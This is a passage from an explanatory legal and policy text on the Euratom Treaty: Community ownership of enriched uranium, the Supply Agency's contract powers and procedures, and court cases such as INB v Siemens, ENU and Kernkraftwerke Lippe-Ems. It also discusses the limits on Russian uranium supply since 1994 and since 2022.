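The Treaty's wording supports this. Article 91 leaves to national law only the ownership of things that do not belong to the Community. If national law also governed a private title to enriched uranium, the drafters would have had little reason to limit it in this way. Article 89 credits producers and importers with the value of what becomes Community property, much as if they had sold it.

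Commercial practice fits the literal reading less well, because utilities and traders make contracts that transfer title to enriched uranium between companies. If only the Community has title, such a contract can transfer at most the right of use. The treaty does not specify whether a holder can sell that right, or enforce it in court against a thief or a warehouse that refuses to return the fuel. Under Mathijsen's theory, a holder could rely on ordinary private ownership in such disputes, subject to the Community's administrative title.

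### Fourteen cylinders of Brazilian uranium

German judges had to consider these theories when three companies went to court over uranium from the same Brazilian stock. The Bundesgerichtshof, Germany's highest civil court, gives the fullest account of the facts in *V ZR 135/11* (2012).

Industrias Nucleares do Brasil (INB) obtains fuel for Brazil's nuclear power stations. In the 1980s it ordered enriched uranium from Urenco, a European company that enriched it in Britain. INB then stored the uranium with Siemens in Germany, first at Hanau and later at Lingen, as Nuclear Engineering International reported.

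In March 1994 INB agreed to lend uranium in fourteen of the cylinders to Nuexco Exchange, a Swiss trading company. The contract said that ownership would pass to Nuexco on delivery. Nuexco would pay INB for the use of the uranium and later return a similar quantity. Nuexco had also borrowed $18.5 million from UBS, a Swiss bank. A 1989 agreement gave UBS a pledge over any goods specified in later correspondence, so it could take those goods if Nuexco did not repay.

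The transfer took place on paper, so nobody had to move a cylinder. In April 1994 Nuexco's Denver affiliate told INB to have the uranium credited to a Siemens subsidiary's account at the store. An INB director passed the instruction to Siemens. Eleven days later the same director asked the subsidiary to credit the uranium to the Denver affiliate.

The Denver company went bankrupt in February 1995 and Nuexco Exchange in April 1996. INB tried to cancel everything its director had agreed to and demanded the uranium from Siemens, while UBS claimed it under the pledge. Texas Utilities, an American power company that had made a deal with the Denver affiliate, also claimed uranium from INB's stock. A court in Osnabrück ruled against INB in 2000.

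On appeal, INB turned to the Euratom treaty to try to recover the uranium for itself. It argued that the uranium had become Community property when Urenco enriched it, so INB could not have transferred title to Nuexco and Nuexco could not have pledged it to UBS.

### The German court's questions and the answers from Luxembourg

The appeal court in Oldenburg sent eleven questions to the Court of Justice. Poiares Maduro (2006) advised the Court on them in *Industrias Nucleares do Brasil and Siemens* as advocate general, an independent lawyer who proposes an answer before the judges decide.

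The German judges asked basic questions about the ownership chapter. One was whether anyone could acquire and transfer ordinary title under the German Civil Code to material that already belonged to the Community. A yes would have supported Mathijsen's idea of two titles, and a no would have supported the literal reading. The judges also asked whether the holder's right under Article 87 was a special kind of property, existing alongside the rights in the German code. If it was, a utility without title would still have had a right it could defend against third parties, which would have been a middle way between the two readings. They also asked whether "produced" in Article 86 included enrichment.

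On 12 September 2006 the Court ruled without deciding any of these points. Times Higher Education's *Uranium enrichment comes within "processing" under Euratom Treaty* (2006) lists five rulings, two of which interpret Article 75, which exempts foreign customers whose material a Community plant processes and returns. The Court held that enrichment counts as processing, and that the customer need not get its own uranium back so long as the quantity and quality correspond to what it supplied. It also held that a foreign company does not become subject to the treaty's rules for Community companies merely by ordering enrichment in the Community, or by storing or trading the uranium there. Two foreign companies trading uranium stored in the Community did not need the Commission's consent.

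If INB's order fell under the exemption, the Community never owned the uranium and could not have blocked the later transfers as its owner. Nuclear Engineering International considered the ruling probably bad news for INB.

The Court also held that the exemption still applies when the enrichment company takes title to the customer's natural uranium on delivery and later transfers title to the enriched uranium to the customer. This ruling assumes that a private company can own enriched uranium in the Community. But it concerns only foreign orders, to which the ownership chapter does not apply, so it does not prove Mathijsen right.

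The case also settled an older dispute. *Neuere Entwicklungen des Euratom-Rechts* (Grunwald, 2010), a survey by a Commission legal adviser, describes decades of disagreement between the Commission and France over enrichment for foreign customers. France called it processing, which meant companies only had to notify the Agency. The Commission and the Agency called it production, because the plants in the Community added the decisive value, and concluded that the Agency's full monopoly applied. The Commission repeated its argument before the Court and lost, so companies only had to notify the Agency of such contracts (Agence Europe, 2006).

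The ruling left some doubt about whether the Community owns uranium that Community plants enrich for Community utilities. If enrichment is processing, it might not also be production under Article 86. But it can be both, since a plant that processes natural uranium produces enriched uranium. If enrichment were not production, the Community would own enriched fuel from America and plutonium from its members' reactors, but not uranium enriched by a Dutch plant for a Dutch utility, and it is hard to see why the drafters would have wanted that.

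The Court had discussed Community ownership once before, in a 1978 ruling. The British government was still studying that ruling in July 1979, according to the British parliamentary record (Hansard, 1979). In 2006 the Court could have explained how Community ownership related to national property law, but it didn't need to because it assumed that the exemption applied.

### The bank's pledge after 2006

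The case went back to Germany, where the Oldenburg court rejected INB's appeal in 2007. The Bundesgerichtshof overturned that decision in 2010 and sent the case back. The Oldenburg court then ruled against UBS, and in July 2012 the Bundesgerichtshof overturned that ruling and sent the case back again.

Most of the 2012 judgment is about ordinary commercial law. The Oldenburg judges had decided that the Siemens subsidiary, not Nuexco, owned the uranium, but they had not looked up the law of Colorado, which governed the relevant contract. Under that contract, the Denver company expressly kept title at all times. The Oldenburg judges had also suggested that the subsidiary owned the uranium while the Denver company owned it as security for a debt. The federal judges replied that German property law does not allow both at once. The same objection would apply to Mathijsen's theory if the Community's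 title were ordinary German ownership, so his theory works only if Article 86 creates a different kind of title.

The federal judges turned to Euratom only at the end. They said that if UBS had a valid pledge under German law, the Oldenburg court would have to check that pledge against the treaty. It would first have to decide whether INB's order qualified for the exemption in Article 75. The Court of Justice had required such an order to be neutral for the Community's supply, neither adding to nor drawing on the material available to Community users. The uranium had been in Germany for years before INB lent it to Nuexco, which may have made the order's neutrality less obvious.

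If the exemption did not apply, the pledge might be invalid. The federal judges cited Advocate General Poiares Maduro, who had argued in his opinion that whatever kind of ownership Article 86 creates, it must at least stop others from acquiring rights in the material as security for debts, because such transfers would undermine the Community's powers of control. The judges said that only the Court of Justice could decide this and that it had not yet done so.

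The argument is plausible but not conclusive. Euratom inspects foreign customers' uranium under Article 75 without owning it, so a private claim to the material does not necessarily prevent control. A bank enforcing a pledge would also still need the Agency to conclude any sale to a Community user. But a pledge would let a lender that Euratom had never approved decide what happened to the uranium after a bankruptcy. A leasing company has similar power when a customer stops paying, and Mathijsen thought leases were compatible with Community ownership. The difference may be that the Agency would know about a lease when it concluded the supply contract, whereas UBS and Nuexco arranged their pledge between themselves.

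In a companion judgment, the Bundesgerichtshof (2012) dismissed INB's appeal against Texas Utilities and declared the main dispute between them at an end. In the UBS case, INB relied on the Euratom treaty to argue that the Community had become the owner of the uranium when Urenco enriched it. The judges found a basic weakness in this argument because INB had not explained why Siemens should return the uranium to INB if the Community owned it and the treaty had also invalidated INB's storage contract with Siemens. The Community was not a party to the lawsuit, although it owned the fourteen cylinders under INB's argument.

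## How does the Supply Agency control purchases?

The Supply Agency controls purchases mainly by signing contracts that utilities and suppliers have already negotiated. A utility chooses its own uranium supplier and negotiates the price, but the contract is void until the Agency signs it. The treaty's drafters had planned for the Agency to collect the Community's orders and offers and match them itself. They wrote its rules in case uranium ran short, but there was a surplus by the time the Agency opened.

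### The market the treaty planned

Chapter 6 of the treaty, Articles 52 to 76, contains the original plan. Under Article 60 in the European Union's consolidated text, users tell the Agency what material they need, where it should come from, what they will use it for, and when and at what price they want it. Producers tell the Agency what they can offer. The Agency then tells all users what is on offer and how much demand there is, and sets a deadline for orders. After receiving the orders, it announces the terms on which it can fill them.

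If orders exceed supply, the Agency has to divide the material in proportion to the orders. Suppose a mine offers 100 tonnes and three utilities order 100, 60 and 40 tonnes. Orders are twice the supply, so each utility gets half of what it ordered, or 50, 30 and 20 tonnes. Equal access means that a utility from the mine's own country gets no more than its share. A utility that expects a shortage could exploit this rule by ordering twice what it needs. Article 61 partly protects against this by letting the Agency ask users for advance payments as security.

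The Agency must meet every order "unless prevented from so doing by legal or material obstacles", a phrase that became important when companies later contested its refusals. An exhausted mine would be a material obstacle, and a supplier country's ban on the intended use would presumably be a legal one.

This matching of supply and demand is supposed to set prices. If a seller uses its prices to favour certain users, the Agency reports it to the Commission, which can reset the price of those offers. The Council can fix prices outright, but only if every government agrees. The Agency can also suggest that users who have placed orders pay an equalised price, so that what they pay doesn't depend on which mine they are matched with.

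The treaty allows the Agency to build up commercial stocks to smooth deliveries, and the Commission to hold emergency stocks if the Council approves the financing. S&P Global reports that, according to the Agency, EU utilities have also been adding to their own stocks.

Governments also had duties under the plan. If a country persistently neglected promising uranium deposits, the Council could find it at fault by a qualified majority. The country and its companies would then lose their right of equal access to other sources in the Community until it did better.

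### First refusal on Community production

The right of option gives the Agency the first chance to buy what mines and plants in the Community produce. A producer must offer its output to the Agency before using, transferring or storing it. A company that both mines ore and refines it into metal can choose at which stage to make the offer. If the Agency declines, the producer may process the material further and must then offer the result. The producer may instead sell abroad if the Commission authorises it, but it can't offer foreign buyers better terms than it offered the Agency.

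The option works differently for special fissile material because the Community already owns it. Under Article 57, the Agency acquires only the right to use and consume such material. To obtain that right over the plutonium in a utility's spent fuel, the Agency would have to make a contract with the utility. But Article 62 lets the utility keep the plutonium for its own needs, store it with the Agency's permission or pass it to certain connected companies. The option therefore covers little more than material the producer does not want to keep.

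The Agency's right of option applies to even less uranium today. Imports cover all of the EU's demand for fresh uranium, according to World Nuclear News's coverage of the Agency's 2025 annual report, so the EU has no significant mine output for the Agency to claim first.

Enrichment is a bigger business in the Community; EU plants accounted for about 73 per cent of the enrichment delivered in 2025, according to Agency figures cited by S&P Global. But the plants are often enriching uranium that belongs to a customer. The Agency's current *Rules of the Supply Agency of the European Atomic Energy Community* (2021) list enriched uranium as Community production where the enrichment company owned the uranium it started with. The list is not exhaustive, but it suggests that the Agency does not believe it has an option on a Dutch utility's uranium that a Dutch plant has enriched. The Agency's rules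 cannot change the treaty, so they do not settle whether such uranium is "produced" in the Community under Article 86, the question the Court of Justice left open in 2006.

### The exclusive right and its exceptions

The exclusive right to conclude contracts matters more than the option because it also covers imports. Under Article 65, the Agency may change the country of origin a user asked for if the user gets terms at least as good. Member states are not free to bypass the Agency through agreements with foreign countries, because they first need the Commission's consent to any part that includes deliveries of nuclear material.

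The treaty has three main exceptions:

| Exception | What it allows | Control that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Unmet or overpriced orders (Article 66) | Users can buy directly from suppliers outside the Community for one year, or longer if the problem persists. | The Commission must first find that the Agency cannot deliver in reasonable time or without excessive prices. It can object to a proposed contract within a month. |
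| Small quantities (Article 74) | Laboratories can trade the small amounts normal in research. | The Commission grants the exemption, and the companies or laboratories report their transactions to the Agency every quarter. |
| Processing (Article 75) | A company can send material away for processing, such as conversion or enrichment, and get it back. | The companies notify the Agency, and the material remains under safeguards. |

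Adenauer and Mollet agreed on the first exception in November 1956. It is narrower than German industry might have liked, because a utility cannot decide for itself that the Agency has failed. It also matters less than its place in the negotiations would suggest, because a utility that already chooses its own supplier and negotiates its own price has little reason to ask the Commission for permission to do so.

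Processing is the exception that utilities use in ordinary business. To prevent one way of abusing it, the Agency treats the whole of any enrichment contract that also includes a sale of uranium as a supply contract, which needs its signature.

### Surplus and the eight-day rule

When the Agency opened in June 1960, only special fissile material came fully under its new procedures. The Euratom Commission's *Decision fixing the date on which the Euratom Supply Agency shall take up its duties* (1960) delayed full application to ores and source material by six months, during which the Commission itself approved the contracts.

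The Euratom Supply Agency's *Rules of the Supply Agency of the European Atomic Energy Community* (1960) followed the treaty's plan by default. The Agency would find out what users needed, invite tenders from producers in the Community, decide whether to use its option, and tell users what terms they could have. But if the Commission, after hearing the Agency's advisory committee, found that a product was in clear surplus, it could direct the Agency to use a simplified procedure for that product.

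Under that procedure, the Agency published general conditions for contracts, and buyers and sellers negotiated and signed their own contracts, then sent them to the Agency. If the Agency did not object within eight days of receiving a contract, the law treated the Agency as having concluded it.

About a year later, Mathijsen reported a surplus of practically all nuclear products and described the shortcut as the system in use, without mentioning that the rules excluded special fissile material from it. He asked whether the Agency's exclusive right required it to become a party to every contract, which he thought would cause unnecessary delays. He believed the eight-day rule respected the spirit of the treaty and still gave the Agency all the information it needed about prices and the state of the market.

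He was right about the information, but the change went further than he acknowledged. A common buyer is most useful in a shortage, when it can ration supplies and stop the richest customers from outbidding the rest. In a surplus, the three utilities in the example above would all receive their full orders, so the rule on proportional shares would have no effect. If the Agency had exercised its option, it would have been buying uranium that nobody needed, with its own capital or users' advance payments. Utilities would have waited through circulars, tenders and deadlines to get material that a mining company was eager to sell them. The Agency's ability to see each contract and stop it remained useful.

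Direct negotiation began because of a surplus, but it continued when future supply was in doubt. By July 1975 the Agency considered the outlook for ores and source material uncertain in the short and medium term. The Euratom Supply Agency's *Regulation of the Supply Agency of the European Atomic Energy Community* (1975) still let users negotiate freely with producers of their choice, whether or not there was a surplus, rather than returning to central matching. The reason it gave was that direct contacts between users and producers already existed and ought to continue.

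Under the 1975 procedure, a contract no longer became valid simply because the Agency had not responded. The Agency had to sign or refuse it within ten working days and explain any refusal. Users also had to report how many tenders they had received, the quantities offered and the range of prices, so the Agency could see the offers they had turned down as well as the one they had accepted.

### The rules since 2021

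The amended rules stayed in force until the end of June 2021. By then, the market had many more companies and had come to include traders who bought uranium only to resell it. In its *Decision of the Supply Agency of the European Atomic Energy Community*, the Euratom Supply Agency concluded that the old rules might put its ability to do its job at risk. Its advisory committee had supported new rules in May 2016, but the Agency did not adopt them until January 2021. They took effect on 1 July, after the Commission approved them, as the treaty requires, in *Commission Decision (EU) 2021/986* (2021).

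The current rules make direct negotiation the normal procedure for all nuclear materials, including enriched uranium and plutonium, which both earlier shortcuts had left out. They also require the Agency's signature on every contract, whereas in 1960 a contract became valid if the Agency did not respond within eight days. A company that gets no response today can complain to the Commission about the lack of a decision, but it has no contract until the Agency signs.

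The Agency may object to any contract that "might prejudice the achievement of the Treaty's objectives". This test is broad because those objectives range from regular supply to equal access. The Agency must give its reasons, and the companies can take a refusal to the Commission, which must decide within a month under Article 53.

### A uranium purchase today

The utility in the earlier example, which is buying ten tonnes of uranium from a Canadian mine, can ask several mines and traders for offers, choose one and settle the terms without consulting the Agency. The contract must state the uranium's quantity, chemical form and origin, its price or how the price will be calculated, and how long the contract will run. It must also state whether the uranium will physically move or only change owners in a warehouse's books, as the fourteen Brazilian cylinders did. The answer to Mathijsen's question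 is now yes, because the rules list the Agency among the contracting parties.

Suppose the utility and the mine sign on Monday 7 September 2026. They have ten working days, until 21 September, to send all the originals to the Agency with a submission form. The Agency's guide for companies, *Contract management*, advises them to discuss any uncertainties before they submit. If the complete papers arrive on the last day, the Agency has until 5 October to decide.

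If the Agency asks for more information, the ten days start only when it has received all of it. The Agency may refuse the contract if a clarification does not arrive within ten working days. Contracts for more than ten years also need the Commission's authorisation and are not subject to the ten-day limit.

If the Agency agrees, it signs the originals, keeps one and returns the rest with a reference number. The mine then delivers to the utility, and the utility pays the mine. The Agency must also sign any later amendment to the contract.

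The utility still has to get its uranium converted, enriched and made into fuel. For these services, it only has to notify the Agency within ten working days of signing each contract, and the Agency replies with a reference number. The utility could instead buy uranium that is already enriched from the Dutch enrichment company, but the Agency would have to sign that contract. The Agency's power over enrichment therefore depends partly on whether the utility buys enrichment as a service or buys enriched uranium.

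After a contract is signed, the utility fills in a questionnaire each January if the Agency asks for one. It covers the past year's deliveries and prices, the utility's stocks and its future needs. The Agency, which was meant to help set the market price, now uses market information to publish analyses and, once a year, three price indices for natural uranium delivered to EU utilities. World Nuclear News' *Euratom Supply Agency marks diamond anniversary* reports that the Council expanded this work in 2008 by giving the Agency a nuclear market observatory.

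### Seventeen staff and an emergency power

The Agency does all this with a staff of 17 in Luxembourg, according to the European Union's *Euratom Supply Agency (ESA)*, under its director-general, Michael Hübel. The market it watches is large for an office of that size. The Agency's 2025 annual report, completed on 30 June 2026, put deliveries of Russian uranium to the EU at 2,346 tonnes, or 15.98 per cent of the total, in World Nuclear News' summary. Total deliveries were therefore about 14,700 tonnes:

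2,346 ÷ 0.1598 ≈ 14,700 tonnes

Under the treaty, the Euratom Supply Agency was supposed to have financial autonomy and could charge for transactions, but in 1960 the Council postponed the charge indefinitely. The Agency now depends on a contribution from the EU's general budget. The Commission adopts the Agency's budget and pays its salaries directly. The Agency spends its own money on things like computer systems, travel, committee meetings and publications, and sets nothing aside for buying uranium. The Commission therefore controls the Agency's staff costs, in addition to having formal powers to give it directives and veto its decisions.

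On paper, this small agency can still take over the market. If it finds that regular supply is in danger, for example because users cannot get material in reasonable time or have to pay excessive prices, it can suspend direct negotiation and switch to the "centralised procedure" under the 2021 rules. The switch takes effect when the Agency publishes its decision in the EU's Official Journal, and contracts already signed stay under the old procedure. From then on, customers outside the Community can receive covered material only after Community users' needs are met.

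The rules specify when the centralised procedure begins but give little detail on how it would work. Unlike the 1960 rules, they set no timetable for tenders, so the Agency would presumably fall back on Article 60, which shares out supplies proportionally. Export priority would do little to secure natural uranium, since the EU imports all the fresh uranium it needs and a Canadian mine has no duty to sell to it. The Agency could divide up any supplies it contracted for, but it has no money of its own to outbid other buyers. In June 2026 its advisory committee, citing an increasingly complex market, revived a working group on security of supply.

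## When has the Agency refused or limited a purchase?

In January 1994 the Agency barred a German utility from buying 400 tonnes of uranium from the former Soviet Union, and the European courts upheld the decision. In an earlier dispute, a Portuguese mining company wanted the Agency to buy its uranium or find it a customer, and the Agency did neither. The Agency could block a purchase without spending anything, but helping the mining company would have meant spending money or making utilities pay more. Since 2022 the Commission and the member governments have taken the lead on Russian supplies.

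### A Portuguese mine without a customer

Empresa Nacional de Urânio (ENU) mined uranium in Portugal and had to export all of it because the country had no nuclear power stations. Électricité de France (EDF), the French state utility, bought about 73 per cent of it under a long-term contract. ENU sold the rest on the spot market, where buyers make single purchases at current prices. Spot prices then fell below ENU's production costs, and EDF decided to sign no more long-term contracts. ENU built up unsold stocks and ran into severe financial difficulties, according to the European Court of Justice's *Empresa Nacional de Urânio SA v Commission of the European Communities* (1993).

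In October 1987 and again a year later, ENU asked the Agency to use its right of option on 350 tonnes of uranium concentrate. According to the advocate general's opinion in the case (on lagen.nu, a Swedish legal database), ENU wanted the Agency itself to buy the stocks. The Agency answered that the problem was serious and would get its attention. In December 1989, after a third request, the Commission agreed that supply policy should include a "special course of action" for cases like this one. The Agency drew up a plan and asked utilities to take some of the uranium, but none did.

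ENU formally complained to the Commission in December 1990. It wanted the Commission to make the Agency apply the treaty's supply chapter and to warn utilities against importing uranium while ENU's remained unsold. It also wanted compensation. The Commission acknowledged the complaint in January and promised to look into it. ENU had heard nothing more by April, so it sued.

The Court ruled for ENU on 16 February 1993. It held that several years of sympathetic letters without a purchase amounted to an implied refusal, which ENU could challenge under Article 53 like an express one. The Commission should therefore have decided within a month whether the refusal was justified, and its interim reply did not count as a decision. The Court did not say that the Agency should have bought the uranium.

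The European Commission ruled against ENU five months later. In *93/428/Euratom* (1993), it wrote that neither the treaty nor the Agency's rules contained a "Community preference", a duty to buy from producers inside the Community before importing. Utilities could negotiate with any producer, and they had turned ENU down because its prices were too high. The Commission held that the promised special course of action could only mean serious efforts to persuade the utilities, which the Agency had been making since 1987.

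ENU had argued that the imports were irregular because the Commission had never found that the Agency could not supply users at a reasonable price, a finding Article 66 requires. The Commission replied that Article 66 was for crises, and that utilities were not bypassing the Agency because they sent it their import contracts to sign.

This answer is convincing on imports but less so on the right of option. The Commission explained that the Agency exercised both the option and its exclusive right by signing contracts that users and producers had negotiated. But a producer needs the option only when it has no buyer, and then there is no contract for the Agency to sign. Under this interpretation, producers had to offer their output to the Agency, which was not obliged to take it.

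Cost probably mattered too, although the Commission did not mention it. In 1998 the average price under long-term contracts was 34 ECU (the forerunner of the euro) per kilogram, according to the Euratom Supply Agency's *Annual Report 1998* (1998). At that price ENU's 350 tonnes would have cost roughly 10 million to 12 million ECU, depending on whether the tonnage refers to the concentrate or the uranium in it. The Agency had no budget for a purchase of that size, and if utilities still refused to pay ENU's price, it would have had to store the uranium or sell it at a loss.

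ENU also sued to annul the Commission's decision and obtain damages. The Court of First Instance, then the lower of the two Community courts, rejected both claims on 15 September 1995. ENU appealed, and the Euratom Supply Agency's *Annual Report 1996* (1996) records that the advocate general recommended rejecting the annulment claim as inadmissible and the damages claim as unfounded. The Court of Justice dismissed the appeal on 11 March 1997. ENU had established that the Commission must answer a complaint on time, but it never got the Agency to buy its uranium.

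The utilities did not want the uranium, and the Agency and the Commission chose not to make them take it. The member governments did not decide the case by a vote. Uranium production in the Community continued to fall, from 1,050 tonnes in 1997 to 800 in 1998, and the Agency expected the mines in Spain and France to close.

### Four hundred tonnes for a German reactor

Kernkraftwerke Lippe-Ems (KLE), which ran a nuclear power station in Germany, had the opposite complaint. The Agency would not let KLE buy the cheap uranium it had found.

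KLE agreed in November 1993 to buy 400 tonnes of natural uranium, in the form of uranium hexafluoride, from the state-owned company British Nuclear Fuels (BNFL). That was more than a year's supply for a large reactor. The Agency received the contract on 29 November and noticed that the price was low and that the contract did not name the country of origin, according to the European Commission's *94/285/Euratom* (1994). When the Agency asked, BNFL replied that the uranium would come from the Commonwealth of Independent States (CIS), a group of former Soviet republics, and probably from Russia.

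On 6 January 1994 the Agency signed the contract on the condition that the uranium did not come from a CIS country, "either directly or indirectly". BNFL could still supply KLE with uranium from elsewhere, but the deal's attraction had been the cheap Russian material. The condition covered indirect supply because companies can exchange uranium of different origins without moving it. In 1998, for example, American producers complained that a Japanese company had sold over 700 tonnes of Australian uranium in the United States while buying almost the same amount from Russia. They called this an indirect import of Russian uranium that evaded American trade limits.

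KLE first complained to the Commission that the Agency had missed its deadline of ten working days. The Commission answered on 4 February that the ten days had started on 15 December, after BNFL disclosed the origin, and had ended on 6 January, the day the Agency signed. KLE then challenged the condition itself, asking the Commission to order the Agency to sign the original contract or to have Euratom pay the extra cost of replacement uranium. The Commission rejected this second complaint on 21 February.

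### What KLE objected to

KLE mainly argued that the Agency's role was "quasi notarial", meaning that it had to sign any contract that met the formal requirements, without judging whether the deal was wise. The Commission pointed out that the rules expressly allowed the Agency to refuse. It added that the treaty's ban on privileged positions for certain users was a legal obstacle to filling the order, because KLE would be privileged if it could buy as much cheap Russian uranium as it liked while others had to limit their purchases.

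That reasoning depends on the Agency already limiting the other users. If every utility had been free to buy Russian uranium, KLE would have had no privilege. KLE said that some users were bypassing the Agency, though it gave no details (France had refused to notify contracts in an earlier dispute). The Commission replied that other users' illegal behaviour could not justify KLE's purchase. That answer is legally sound, but if KLE was right, the limit did the most harm to the companies that obeyed it.

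KLE also said that the treaty contained no policy of spreading purchases across supplier countries, and that the Agency would need new legislation before it could impose one. In reply, the Commission cited a September 1986 resolution in which the Council had called for geographical diversification of the Community's energy supplies. But it rested its case instead on the Agency's exclusive right to conclude contracts, which it argued already included the right to decide with whom and on what terms. It said the Agency had let companies negotiate directly for convenience and had not given up that right.

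The Commission also objected to the low price. In 1990 the Community and the Soviet Union had agreed to trade goods at "market-related prices", which the Commission took to mean prices that reflected production costs and were in line with those of producers in market economies. KLE said this forced users to pay excessive prices, and accused the Agency of controlling prices to benefit Community producers. The Commission denied that it was defending excessive prices, but wrote that the Community's duty to develop a nuclear industry required it to take producers' interests into account. Seven months earlier it had told ENU that Community producers had no preference. The two decisions are compatible, since limiting imports from one region is different from making utilities buy from Portugal.

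KLE's complaint about secrecy was stronger. The Agency had never published a quota, so a utility could not know in advance how much CIS uranium it could buy. The Commission answered that there was no fixed quota. The Agency judged each contract individually and aimed to keep CIS supplies at 20 to 25 per cent of total deliveries. It had discussed this policy with its advisory committee, which included users and producers, and had explained it at a meeting that KLE's representatives attended. The industry had almost unanimously opposed a formal quota system. KLE therefore probably knew about the policy, but could not have used it to predict whether the Agency would approve a particular contract.

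KLE also suggested milder measures. The Agency could have refused BNFL's purchase from its supplier but allowed BNFL's sale to KLE, or the Community could have built up emergency stocks. The Commission thought it would be unfair to approve the sale while knowingly cutting off BNFL's source. Emergency stocks were a matter for the Commission and the Council, not the Agency.

KLE sued over both decisions. In *Kernkraftwerke Lippe-Ems v Commission* (1997), the Court of First Instance ruled against KLE, holding that the Agency had wide discretion in supply policy and that judges should intervene only if the Agency made an obvious error or misused its powers. On appeal, the advocate general concluded that the Agency could lawfully refuse contracts in order to keep supplies diversified. The Court of Justice dismissed the appeal on 22 April 1999, in *Kernkraftwerke Lippe-Ems v Commission* (1999).

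In this case, the Agency's own power decided the result. The Council had endorsed diversification only in general terms and had not voted on a limit for CIS uranium. The Agency set the range, applied it to a single contract and won in court, with the Commission's support throughout. But conditions were favourable, because other countries had plenty of uranium to sell. The refusal therefore cost KLE money and did not threaten to shut down its reactor.

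### The Corfu Declaration and the import share

The member governments gave the policy firmer political support that summer. On 24 June 1994 Russia, the Community and its member states signed the European Communities' *Agreement on Partnership and Cooperation* (1994) in Corfu. In connection with the signing, the Council and the Commission adopted a joint statement on nuclear supplies, known as the Corfu Declaration, which they never officially published. It is generally understood to limit supplies from the former Soviet Union to about a fifth of the Community's needs for both natural uranium and enrichment.

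The declaration came more than five months after the Agency's decision on KLE's contract, so it cannot have been the basis for that decision. The governments were endorsing a practice the Agency had already begun. Their agreement made it harder for Russia to treat the limit as an official's whim, but the Agency still had to apply the limit by signing or refusing contracts.

The Agency did not apply it strictly. It reported the following deliveries of natural uranium from the former Soviet Union to Community utilities. The figures include uranium obtained through exchanges and the natural uranium used to make enriched fuel.

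| Year | Deliveries (tonnes) | Relative to all deliveries under purchase contracts |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 2,700 | 23% |
| 1993 | 2,700 | 22% |
| 1994 | 4,500 | 32% |
| 1995 | 5,200 | 32% |
| 1996 | 6,800 | 43% |
| 1997 | 5,000 | 32% |
| 1998 | 5,300 | 34% |

The share was within the Agency's range when the Agency stopped KLE's purchase. If BNFL had delivered all 400 tonnes in a year like 1993, in place of uranium from elsewhere, the share would have risen from 22 to about 25 per cent, the top of the range. The actual share was far above a fifth in every year after the Corfu Declaration.

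Old contracts partly explain this. The Agency noted in 1996 that deliveries under them were continuing at prices well below its average, and its veto applied only to new contracts. It also described its policy as "flexible and pragmatic" and cited the large CIS share as proof that the region had fair access to the market. The limit was at best a guideline for new contracts, since the market exceeded it by half, and in 1996 reached double the limit.

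Enrichment was closer to the target, with Russian plants supplying 23 per cent of the enrichment delivered to Community utilities in 1995 and 18 per cent in 1996. The Community had large enrichment companies to protect, whereas its uranium mines were closing. The Agency's treatment of depleted uranium, the residue of enrichment, also suggests that it was protecting these companies. Community companies were sending depleted uranium to Russia, where plants with spare capacity enriched it back to roughly the natural level. On its advisory committee's recommendation, the Agency counted the result as Russian uranium if a company sold it as it was, but set no limit if a plant in the Community enriched it further.

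The figures cover only deliveries to utilities. Between 1992 and 1998, companies imported 87,300 tonnes of ex-Soviet uranium into the Community, while utilities received 32,200. Traders and other intermediaries brought in about 80 per cent of the natural uranium. The Agency had traced most of the difference between imports and deliveries to re-exports, uranium awaiting delivery under existing contracts and traders' unsold stocks. By controlling what utilities bought, the Agency could limit their dependence on Russia without preventing companies from importing and storing Russian uranium in the Community.

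Prices did some of the Agency's work for it. During 1998 the spot price of uranium from outside the former Soviet Union fell from about $12 to $9 a pound, while ex-Soviet uranium fell from about $9.50 to $8.50. For a purchase the size of KLE's, about 1.04 million pounds of concentrate, the saving from buying ex-Soviet uranium shrank accordingly:

1.04 million × ($12 − $9.50) ≈ $2.6 million
1.04 million × ($9 − $8.50) ≈ $0.5 million

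That year the Agency concluded only six new contracts for ex-Soviet uranium, fewer than before, for a total of 1,500 tonnes. It thought the narrower gap had encouraged utilities to diversify. Two years earlier it had given another reason for the smaller supply on offer: Russia had gained better access to American customers and hoped to gain Japanese ones.

The Agency also considered using its veto against an ally. In 1998 the US government announced that it was transferring 25,000 to 35,000 tonnes of natural uranium to the United States Enrichment Corporation, which it was about to privatise. The company planned to sell this uranium by 2005. The Agency feared that such a large sale would push prices down until mines closed, leaving utilities dependent on stockpiles that could run out. It announced that it would take "appropriate corrective measures" if the sales harmed the Community's security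 of supply, and cited the KLE judgment as its authority. A veto could have kept the uranium from Community utilities but could not have stopped sales elsewhere from lowering the world price, so the Commission and the Agency protested to Washington. The US government, whose decision the Agency had no legal power to control, agreed not to sell from its remaining stockpile for ten years.

### Russian supplies since 2022

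Dependence on Russia had been a commercial worry, but it became a foreign policy question after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. The EU banned Russian coal and most Russian oil within a year, but not nuclear fuel. Sanctions need the agreement of every member government, and Hungary said it would veto any that covered nuclear energy. Hungary runs four Soviet-designed reactors and had hired Russia's state nuclear company, Rosatom, to build two more.

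According to the Agency's figures, Russian supplies rose before they fell. Between 2022 and 2023, Russia's share of the natural uranium delivered to EU utilities rose from about 17 to 23 per cent, its share of conversion from about 22 to 27 per cent, and its share of enrichment from about 30 to 38 per cent. Some of the increase came from operators of Soviet-designed reactors, who were stockpiling in case deliveries stopped. By 2025 Russia's share of natural uranium was back down to 16 per cent, and all foreign suppliers together, including Russia, provided only about 27 per cent of the enrichment.

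The EU has 19 Soviet-designed reactors, in Bulgaria, the Czech Republic, Finland, Hungary and Slovakia. They use hexagonal fuel assemblies rather than the square ones used in most Western reactors. For years their operators bought almost all their assemblies from TVEL, a Rosatom subsidiary, which usually supplied the uranium and enrichment as well. To change supplier, a utility needs a compatible design, a licence from its national regulator and usually a trial period in the reactor. Since 2022, utilities in all five countries have signed contracts with Westinghouse, an American company, or Framatome, a French one. The first Westinghouse assemblies under these contracts went into Bulgarian and Finnish reactors in 2024.

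These operators have a stronger objection than KLE had. KLE could have bought Canadian or Australian uranium at a higher price, but in 2022 a reactor licensed only for Russian fuel would eventually have had to shut down without it. The Agency must ensure regular supply to all users, so immediately refusing every Russian contract would have been hard to defend under the treaty. This objection weakens as each reactor gains a second supplier.

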